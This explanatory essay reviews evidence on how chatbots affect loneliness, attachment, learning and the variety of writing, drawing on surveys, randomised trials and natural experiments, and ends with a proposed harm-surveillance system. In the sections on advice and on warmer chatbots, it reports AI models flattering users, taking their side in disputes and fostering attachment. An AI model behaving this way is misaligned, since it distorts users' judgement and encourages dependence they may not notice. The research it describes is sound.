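The wording of a survey question can make a large difference to the results. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also reports that about a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The yearly figure includes both people who had one conversation after a bad day and people who had one every night. The daily figure is probably more useful for assessing slow harm.

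Asking people whether a chatbot has harmed them would miss much of the harm that reports miss. A man whose chatbot agrees that his sister has always undermined him, for example, would say no. A survey can avoid this problem by asking separately about chatbot use and loneliness, then comparing the answers, as Gallup did, but the comparison doesn't show what caused the loneliness.

Surveys could still help in studying the reporting chain by directly asking people who believe a chatbot harmed them whether they told the company, a regulator, a doctor or nobody. This would give an estimate of P(reported), but only for harms that people had noticed and blamed on the chatbot.

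### Why a correlation isn't enough

Gallup's finding on loneliness has three possible explanations. Chatbots may make people lonelier, for instance if people talk to them instead of calling a friend. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company. Or something else may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. The Gallup researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations using their survey.

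An invented example shows how the last explanation could work. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and that 200 out of 1,000 young people have recently moved to a new town. Half of the movers are lonely, compared with a tenth of the others. Movers are also more likely to use AI as a friend, because they know fewer people.

| | Use AI as a friend | Of these, lonely | Don't use AI as a friend | Of these, lonely |
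|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved recently | 120 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Didn't move | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |
| Total | 280 | 76 (27%) | 720 | 104 (14%) |

In this example, users are nearly twice as likely to be lonely as non-users, even though the chatbot had no effect on loneliness. If the survey had asked about moving, analysts could compare users who had moved with non-users who had moved, and the difference would disappear. But they can correct only for causes the survey asked about. Gallup found, for example, that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to have no friendships of the kinds it studied. Such young people might well feel lonely and also turn to a chatbot.

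Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether their chatbot use rose before their loneliness or after it. 404 Media describes a study that questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and also found that heavier chatbot use went with more loneliness. Even when chatbot use rises first, something else may have caused both. For example, losing a job might lead someone to start talking to a chatbot and, months later, to feel lonely.

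### What random assignment adds

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random what each person uses. If the 1,000 young people had been split into two groups by coin flips, each group would contain about 100 recent movers, so moving could not explain a difference in loneliness, and neither could any cause the researchers never thought of. If the difference is too large to be luck, and people don't drop out of the two groups for different reasons, it must come from what the groups were assigned to do.

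The best-known trial of this kind with ChatGPT shows how easily people can confuse randomised results with correlations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who exchanged over 300,000 messages with the chatbot in four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

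The researchers found no significant effect of the type of voice or conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to use it more. The heavy users may have been lonelier because they spent so much time with ChatGPT, or they may have talked longer because they were already lonely. Although the trial was randomised, this finding has the same weakness as Gallup's survey.

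The lack of a significant effect also doesn't mean that ChatGPT is harmless. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial could compare different ways of using it but couldn't compare users with non-users. A study of this size could easily miss a small effect, too.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments on sycophancy have found clearer effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested how readily 11 AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post used, but on average the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

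Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. Participants then rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table compares the groups that received sycophantic replies with the others.

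| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |

The participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, so people whose judgement the chatbot had distorted would have had less reason to complain than the others. This fits the thumbs-up ratings from real use that Sharma and colleagues studied, but here participants were randomly assigned, so the difference can't be explained by flattering replies going to users who were easier to please.

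The effect on real disputes was modest, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation and did not check who eventually apologised. In the first experiment, the comparison reply told people that they were wrong, so part of the difference may come from that criticism rather than from the flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that the missing criticism explains some of what Cheng and colleagues found. In practice, though, a user who gets reassurance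 from a chatbot may be missing criticism that a friend would have given.

Their main trial looked for slower effects. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot for the study. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions lower than the neutral group did (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they didn't spend less time with other people.

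A fall of 0.19 points is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs replication. If the fall is real, it is a harm that people are unlikely to report, because a woman who finds her sister slightly less understanding than before would probably blame her sister. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

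### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people become more attached to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. They made five versions of an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, by adjusting its internal activity to make it warmer or colder. They did this rather than rely on written instructions, which users can override by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant.

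The trial randomly assigned each of the 2,028 British adults who joined to one version of the chatbot, and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomly assigned whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. Users of the warm versions also showed more attachment. They felt about six points sadder than users of the cold ones when each week's conversations ended, a gap that grew over the month, and they were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future.

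Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth, on a scale from 0 (the unaltered Llama model) to 1 (the warmest version). The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 and attachment peaked at around 0.5, so commercial chatbots were already fairly close to the level that made people most attached.

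The researchers also looked for people who missed the chatbot more each week while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, but that figure means little by itself, because a quarter of people would show the pattern if both feelings rose or fell at random. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. Roughly 25% of people who used a warm version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those who used a cold one, or one additional person for every 23 users. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one additional person for every 11.

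During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They pressed it only for technical problems, so a harm-reporting system that relied on this button would have missed the growing attachment and signs of dependency that the trial found.

Whether these changes count as harm is debatable. The warm versions made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health after a month. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which is enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Missing a chatbot that does you no harm may be no worse than missing a television series. Kirk and colleagues are more concerned that people will keep returning to something that doesn't benefit them, and have less time for things that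 do. Their trial was too short to show whether this happens.

### Two weeks without AI

Comparing one chatbot with another can't show how using a chatbot affects people compared with using none. A randomised trial could give chatbots to people who have never used one, but such people are getting harder to find and may differ from everyone else. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid existing users to stop.

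Researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked whether participants had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. When asked how their social lives had changed, some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI. But about as many people reported little or no change as reported an improvement.

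These people weren't using AI for company, so a search for emotional conversations would not have found their loneliness. When someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling a parent, the only record is a harmless conversation about food. It would be strange to report this as an injury, even if it happened to millions of people.

The result may be biased. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who believed that AI isolates people may have answered accordingly. The two-week group also earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the others. However, gratitude for the bonus should also have improved their answers about mood and wellbeing, and these did not change significantly. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but the result was similar when the researchers corrected for this.

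The study was also designed to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, three times the size of the one it found. The loneliness result could be due to chance, and the experiment needs to be repeated with more people. The difference was still there two weeks after the experiment ended, at 0.16 standard deviations, which makes it slightly less likely to be due to chance, but only 442 participants answered that survey.

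The trial also casts doubt on hours of use as a measure of dose. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around it, but people who spent more time with AI each day did not.

### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

Claims of benefit need the same checks as claims of harm, because people may also credit a chatbot with an improvement that would have happened anyway. PsyPost reports a study in which talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, eased loneliness. The weight of such a result depends on how long the relief lasts and what the chatbot is compared with.

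Immediate effects are often good. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month and didn't lead to better health. A company that measured only mood at the end of each conversation would have seen a benefit but missed the lack of improvement in health after a month.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student they had never met, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

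The chatbot did about as well as writing a sentence a day. Without that comparison, a critic might have seen only that it did worse than the stranger and concluded that chatbots make students lonelier. The groups had only about 100 students each, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the chatbot. New students are also surrounded by potential friends, so the result may not apply to a housebound widower who might otherwise talk to nobody.

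Larger studies haven't settled the matter. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that conversations with a chatbot can leave people lonelier.

Kirk and colleagues compared their participants with 1,506 similar people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Participants who debated politics with it for a month ended with slightly better emotional health than that group, by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who discussed personal problems ended no better off. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others. If the result holds up, emotional conversations with the chatbot did no direct harm, but people might have spent the time on something more useful.

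### Changes in learning that nobody would report

In education, experiments can find effects that harm reports can't, because schools and universities already measure how much students learn. If students let an AI tutor do their homework and their final grades fell by a third of a standard deviation as a result, a student at the 50th percentile would drop to about the 37th.

Probably no one would report this. A student who gets a slightly worse grade than expected is more likely to blame the exam, the lecturer or a lack of effort than the AI tutor that answered every question politely. No student can know what grade they would have got without it. A teacher might notice that one class did worse than another, but classes differ every year.

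Three trials of AI in education found gains instead, though in two of them teachers played a large part in designing or supervising the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools that instructors designed for their own classes. It found that learning improved by 0.32 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.06 to 0.59). Most of the exams were supervised and on paper, so students could not use AI to raise their marks on those.

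*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 British pupils. Human tutors checked every message that the AI drafted and rewrote it until they were satisfied. Pupils who received these messages solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone. The trial is good evidence for AI tutoring supervised by a human tutor, but much weaker evidence about teenagers using a chatbot alone at home.

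Dropouts can also distort favourable results. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations for English pupils who revised science with an AI platform called Medly. But 31% of the 929 pupils never took the final test (33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group). The trial exaggerated the benefit if the pupils who left the control group were mostly strong ones who saw no point in another test, and understated it if they were mostly weak.

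A complaints system would have recorded none of these gains, and it would probably miss a loss of the same size. Researchers can measure both because exams give every student a score, including those who noticed no change. No such exam exists for friendship or judgement, so trials of chatbots' effects on them have to rely mostly on self-reports.

### Who and what the trials leave out

Not counting follow-up surveys, none of the trials of loneliness or attachment described here lasted longer than four weeks. That is long enough for some effects to appear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which compared three weeks of Replika with a non-AI activity, cites evidence that people need about a week of regular contact to form a relationship with a chatbot. But Allan Brooks's delusion lasted nearly a month, and the 14-year-old who died in 2024 had talked to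 his Character.AI companion for months.

Volunteers also differ from other users. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who felt unable to stop for two weeks would presumably have refused, so the trial probably left out the most dependent users. Those users may benefit most from stopping, or find it most distressing, like the person who reported shaking uncontrollably when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

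Researchers have good ethical reasons to keep people at high risk out of such experiments, since it would be wrong to assign, for example, a suicidal teenager to a sycophantic chatbot. Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants. As a result, the trials provide the least evidence about the users who appear most often in lawsuits and medical journals. Experiments that take something away or make a chatbot safer are easier to justify, and could include more vulnerable people if clinicians supervised them.

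Even a trial with no exclusion criteria would be too small to find rare, severe injuries. If a chatbot causes one such injury per 10,000 users a year, a month-long trial with 2,000 people has about a 2% chance of including at least one. Case reports are much better at finding these injuries, as they were with thalidomide. Trials also measure the people who take part, so they usually miss harm to anyone else, such as a participant's partner.

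Finally, chatbots change faster than researchers can publish. Kirk and colleagues finished their experiments in June 2025 and published the results that December. Even then, the model they used was much smaller than the leading ones. By the time a year-long trial of a commercial chatbot appeared, the company would probably have replaced the model.

Trials of a behaviour should stay useful for longer than trials of a product. If flattery makes people less willing to apologise, next year's flattering chatbots will probably have the same effect. Someone would still have to measure how flattering each new model is, much as Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models for warmth. That takes far less time than another month-long trial, and a company could do it before release.

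## Measuring effects on whole societies

A trial that gives a chatbot to some people and not to others measures what happens to each person, but some effects exist only across a group. If a chatbot suggests the same plot to a thousand novelists, each may write a better book than she would have alone, but readers may find the books harder to tell apart. None of the novelists would have an injury to report, so harm reports would miss this effect.

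### Better stories, less variety

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested this on 293 people in Britain, who each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. The table compares both AI groups with the people who wrote alone.

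| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (roughly, how publishable) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

To measure similarity, the researchers used software that turns each story into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. They then scored how close each list was to the average for the rest of the group, from 0 to 100. The scores for stories people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases are about a tenth of that range. The effect is real but not dramatic, and it's unclear whether a reader would notice it.

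The writers who scored as least creative on a word test beforehand gained the most. When they could get up to five ideas from AI, their stories became about 11% more novel and matched those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use AI but variety falls if they all do.

A simple model shows why counting affected users doesn't measure this kind of harm. Suppose an AI suggests the same plot to everyone who asks, and a share *p* of all writers accept it. The chance that two randomly chosen stories both have that plot is *p*². That is 1% if 10% of writers accept the plot and 25% if 50% do, so five times as many users produce 25 times as much repetition. The harm per user depends on how many other writers accept the plot, so a regulator can't calculate the total by multiplying a fixed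 harm per user by the number of users.

The experiment was artificial because the writers couldn't talk to the AI or change its instructions, and everyone with the same topic got ideas from the same prompt. People who write their own prompts may get more varied ideas.

### Petitions, essays and research

In October 2023 the petition website Change.org gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI tool that drafts petitions from a short description. Australians got it 11 weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effect outside the laboratory. They measured how much petitions changed in the first three countries and subtracted the change in Australia over the same weeks. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything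 that affected all four countries equally. Petitions in the four countries had changed in parallel before the launch, and the method assumes they would have continued to do so without the tool.

The tool made the typical petition about 54 words (49%) longer. The average similarity between two petitions rose by 23%, from 0.240 to about 0.296 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote just over half of the petitions in the countries with access. If it wrote half, only a quarter of pairs would both be AI-written. If those pairs accounted for the whole increase, their similarity nearly doubled, to about 0.46.

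Unlike the story writers, petitioners gained little. Independent raters found the petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But the share that attracted a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error ranging from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. Perhaps polished writing attracts supporters only when other petitions lack it. If so, a trial that gave AI to only a few petitioners would have found a benefit that disappears when everyone has it.

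Most other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. However, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most such studies compare purely human text with purely AI text. They don't cover mixed text, such as an essay in which a student asked a chatbot to improve two paragraphs.

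*AI and jobs* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million papers, which found that individual scientists who used AI benefited but the overall range of research narrowed. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) puts the gain in output and citations at three to five times. But the analyzed papers date from 1980 onwards and involve all kinds of AI, so most of this evidence isn't about chatbots. Scientists who adopt new methods early may also be more productive anyway.

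Loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which combined many studies, found that people working with AI produced more similar ideas in some settings, and that results on creativity differed widely between studies. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) suggests giving the AI a range of personas so that it doesn't steer everyone towards the same ideas. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly adapt to an AI, and finds that the outcome depends partly on whether they share one model or each have a personalised one. A company could therefore widen or narrow the range of a society's writing with a single update, so a measurement from last year might no longer apply.

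### Why societies are hard to measure

The Change.org study had a comparison group because Australia got access later. For chatbots in general, non-users are scarce and probably differ from users in other ways. The choice of comparison group can also reverse a result. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the Reddit posts of people who used AI companions with those of three other groups. The companion users became 18% less interactive relative to one group and 9% more interactive relative to another.

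Chatbots also affect people who never use them. Analyses cited in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* found that wording typical of AI has become more common in academic writing and presentations. People who have never used ChatGPT hear these phrases at conferences and may start using them.

Such spillovers can hide harm. Suppose chatbots make users lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, and make non-users lonelier by 0.06 because their friends call less often. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of only 0.04, but if half the population uses chatbots, average loneliness has risen by 0.08. Spillovers can also exaggerate a benefit. If AI-written applications win users jobs that non-users would otherwise have got, users look better off even though the number of jobs hasn't changed.

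A comparison over time doesn't need non-users, but it does need measurements from before chatbots spread. Good ones probably don't exist for many of the outcomes that matter, such as how readily people apologise after an argument. Writing is an exception because old texts survive. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), for example, examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction.

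Even with a good baseline, other things change at the same time. If a country bans phones in schools in the year that its teenagers take up companion chatbots, the two effects on loneliness could cancel out and leave the national average flat. Some effects will also take decades to appear. A child who learns to write with a chatbot at age eight in 2026 will probably start work around 2040, when almost everyone else will have used one too.

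Finally, people may agree that something has changed but disagree about whether the change is bad. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of researchers' native languages in their English abstracts. The traces had weakened since AI writing tools arrived, and they weakened further when an AI rewrote the abstracts. A linguist might regret this loss of variety, while a Korean scientist whose reviewers used to complain about her English might welcome it. Better data can't settle that disagreement, but it can show who gains and who loses.

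### How many people a study needs

Effects on a society are often small per person, and small effects need very large samples. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²*

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group. A difference of 0.02 is ten times smaller, so detecting it requires a hundred times as many people, about 39,000 per group.

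These numbers hold only if everyone in one group uses the chatbot and no one in the other does. Researchers who compare towns or countries rarely find such a large difference in usage. If 60% of people in one town use chatbots and 40% in another, usage differs by only 20 percentage points. The difference between the towns' averages is then a fifth of the effect on users, and the sample has to be 25 times as large to detect it.

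| True effect on users | People per group, all users against no users | People per group, usage 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 390 | 9,800 |
| 0.02 standard deviations | 39,000 | 980,000 |

An effect as small as 0.02 is worth looking for because, as Rose argued, a small risk to a large population can harm many people. Suppose depression follows a bell curve and the worst-off 10% of people need treatment. If everyone moves 0.02 standard deviations towards depression, the share above the same threshold rises to about 10.36%. Among 100 million users, that is roughly 355,000 more people who need treatment.

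The sample sizes in the table are also too small, because people in the same town share schools, employers and local news. A thousand of them therefore provide less information than a thousand people from all over a country. If differences between towns account for 1% of the variation in an outcome, and researchers survey 1,000 people in each town, they need about 11 times as many people. Each group then needs 108,000 people instead of 9,800, or 108 towns instead of ten.

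A larger sample reduces only random error. With a million people in each group, a study could detect a difference of 0.004 standard deviations, but a slight mismatch in age or income between the groups could easily produce a difference that size. For effects this small, a fair comparison usually matters more than a larger sample.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early expansion provided one such comparison. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages over the next two years or so. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined these arrival dates with a large, repeated survey of students' health. They checked whether mental health got worse at each college after Facebook arrived, relative to colleges that did not have it yet.

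"Social Media and Mental Health" estimates that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The evidence suggested that Facebook made students compare themselves unfavourably with their peers. The study included all students at a college, whether or not they had joined Facebook, so the estimate covers some spillovers that comparing users with non-users would miss.

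More selective colleges generally got Facebook earlier, so the result depends on assuming that their students' mental health would otherwise have followed the same trend as other students'. Facebook in 2004 was also a website for students, without today's algorithmic feeds or smartphone apps. The comparison worked only during the rollout, because once every college had Facebook, there were none without it left to compare.

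Researchers still disagree about whether social media harmed teenagers in the years that followed. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He points out that the rise happened in several countries at about the same time, particularly among girls. He also argues that the harm works through groups. A girl who gives up social media alone loses touch with friends who stay, so an experiment that asks individuals to quit could find no benefit even if the whole group would be better off quitting together.

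Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of over 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. A 2023 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Haidt and Jean Twenge object that averaging over all screens and both sexes hides a stronger link between social media and girls' mental health.

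The 0.4% sounds more reassuring than it should. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.063. If teenagers were split evenly into heavy and light users, that correlation would mean a gap in well-being of about 0.13 standard deviations. If 10% of the light users were unhappy enough to need help, about 12.4% of the heavy users would be. This difference would matter a great deal if technology caused it, but it would have no bearing on technology policy if unhappiness caused the heavy use.

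Social media had already reached nearly every teenager in rich countries before researchers began seriously debating its effects on society. The same is now happening with chatbots, except that ChatGPT was available in many countries from the start, while Facebook spread gradually from college to college.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The clearest natural experiment on a general chatbot came from removing access to it. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban is useful for studying economic effects because the regulator acted to uphold privacy law, not in response to those effects.

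Most of the research concerns programmers, because the website GitHub publicly records their work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Other measures of their output didn't change significantly, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no organisation.

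The researchers later extended the work to 36,000 users. In *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, they report that less experienced Italian programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT. This may be because ChatGPT makes mistakes that beginners struggle to spot.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, got the opposite result from the same ban. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and fell most among less experienced developers. Use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more. Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier study missed the fall because it covered only the four days on either side of the ban, while software projects take weeks.

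The longer study is more convincing about lasting effects, but the ban didn't stop everyone from using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians quickly turned to tools for getting around it, such as virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Suppose that 30% of Italian developers had been using ChatGPT and a third of them got around the ban. Usage then fell by 20 percentage points, so an average fall in output of 6.4% across all developers would mean that those who stopped using ChatGPT produced 32% less. That is high but not absurd, since a field experiment cited by Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI coding tool. Bonabi and colleagues also ran checks that suggest workarounds made little difference to their estimates.

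Other researchers used the ban to study Italian companies' share values and the number of reviews consumers wrote. These studies measured what was easy to count every day, and none shows whether Italians were lonelier, slept better or trusted their own judgement more. The ban would also have been a poor test of harm that develops slowly, because it lasted four weeks and came four months after ChatGPT's launch, before most people had built habits around it.

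### Outages and altered companions

Outages are more common than bans, and users can't predict them. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) argues that people often notice how much they depend on a technology only when it breaks. In its study, knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without AI. A real outage usually lasts hours, which is long enough to show whether people can still do their jobs but too short to affect their friendships. An outage can also hit every country at once, but researchers could still compare places by time of day, since afternoon in New York is the middle of the night in Singapore.

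Companies also withdraw or change particular chatbots. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 such events on 19 platforms, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. It compares daily Reddit posts before and after each event, using other Reddit communities to allow for general trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal feelings and grief rose immediately after the events. Several of these rose more when the change removed more of what had sustained users' relationships with the chatbot.

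These results probably overstate the typical reaction. Except for complete shutdowns and loss of access, Do and colleagues included an event only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly, so some increase in distress was almost guaranteed. Reddit data also covers only the people who post. If distressed users post ten times a day while contented ones stay silent, the average post becomes much sadder even if nobody else's mood has changed.

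Distress after losing a companion doesn't show that having one was harmful, either, since people grieve for good relationships too. The loss is itself a harm, and companies could reduce it with advance notice. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended.

One of these events, Character.AI's decision in late 2025 to bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, could support a better design. Teenagers just below and just above 18 are very similar, so a sudden difference between them in sleep or mental health after the ban would be good evidence of its effect. Researchers would need health records with exact ages, and would have to account for users who lied about their age and for other things that change at 18.

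### What Sentinel does for medicines

Drug regulators now actively look for risks in medicines already on sale instead of waiting for natural experiments. In the US, a 2007 law, passed three years after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, required the FDA to build a system for this. The FDA began its *Sentinel Initiative* in 2008, and the full system opened in 2016. By April 2024 it covered 128.7 million Americans with current health insurance records, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025).

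The FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains that insurers and other health organisations, rather than the FDA, keep these records and convert them to a common format. Sentinel's staff send the same program to each organisation, which runs it on its own computers and returns results that don't identify patients. Officials can therefore study tens of millions of people without creating a national file of their illnesses.

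Sentinel works alongside individual reports. For example, doctors raised a suspicion about beta-blockers when they described a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously during treatment with one of them, nadolol. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took these drugs and how often they had low blood sugar, and then added the risk to the drugs' labels. Evidence from Sentinel can also support looser rules. It contributed to the FDA's decision in 2025 to end a mandatory safety programme for clozapine, an antipsychotic.

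So far Sentinel has been more useful for checking suspected side effects than for finding new ones. Its routine searches for unexpected side effects had produced two statistical alerts by the end of 2024, and the FDA closed both without a full evaluation. The records are often inadequate even for checking a known concern. Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA judged them inadequate for 60 safety concerns because they lacked clinical details such as laboratory results, and for 25 because they didn't follow patients for long enough, mostly in studies of cancer. For nine, patients could buy a relevant medicine without a prescription, so nobody recorded who took it.

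Chatbots have that last problem on a far larger scale. A chatbot version of Sentinel would first need a record of exposure: how long each person used a chatbot, which version, and for what broad purpose. Companies could classify conversations on their own computers, much as Anthropic does with Clio, and keep the text out of the system.

Linking use to illness is harder for chatbots than for drugs. An American insurer usually has records of both a patient's prescriptions and her later hospital visits. With chatbots, the company has the record of use and the hospital has the record of illness, so someone would have to link them. An independent body could do this by matching coded identifiers and then deleting them. Donated transcripts could help explain individual cases, but surveillance of a whole population would probably need legal powers to make companies take part. It would have to cover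 several companies, because someone who appears to have stopped using chatbots may have switched to another company's.

Health records would show hospital admissions, prescriptions and deaths, but not most of the diffuse harm. Doctors rarely record that a patient has become slightly lonelier or less willing to apologise. The system would also need a regular survey of a random sample of the population, including non-users, and a way to measure variety, such as collecting anonymous school essays each year. Both would have to start soon, because each year of delay makes the baseline worse.

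When companies make a default model less flattering, they could also create a fair comparison by releasing it first in randomly chosen towns and recording the dates. Researchers would then compare whole towns, so the results would include effects on users' friends and families. If the change improved users' wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations but reached only a fifth of each town's population, surveying 1,000 people in each of about 216 towns would be enough to detect the effect. Half of those towns would have to wait a few months for the new model.

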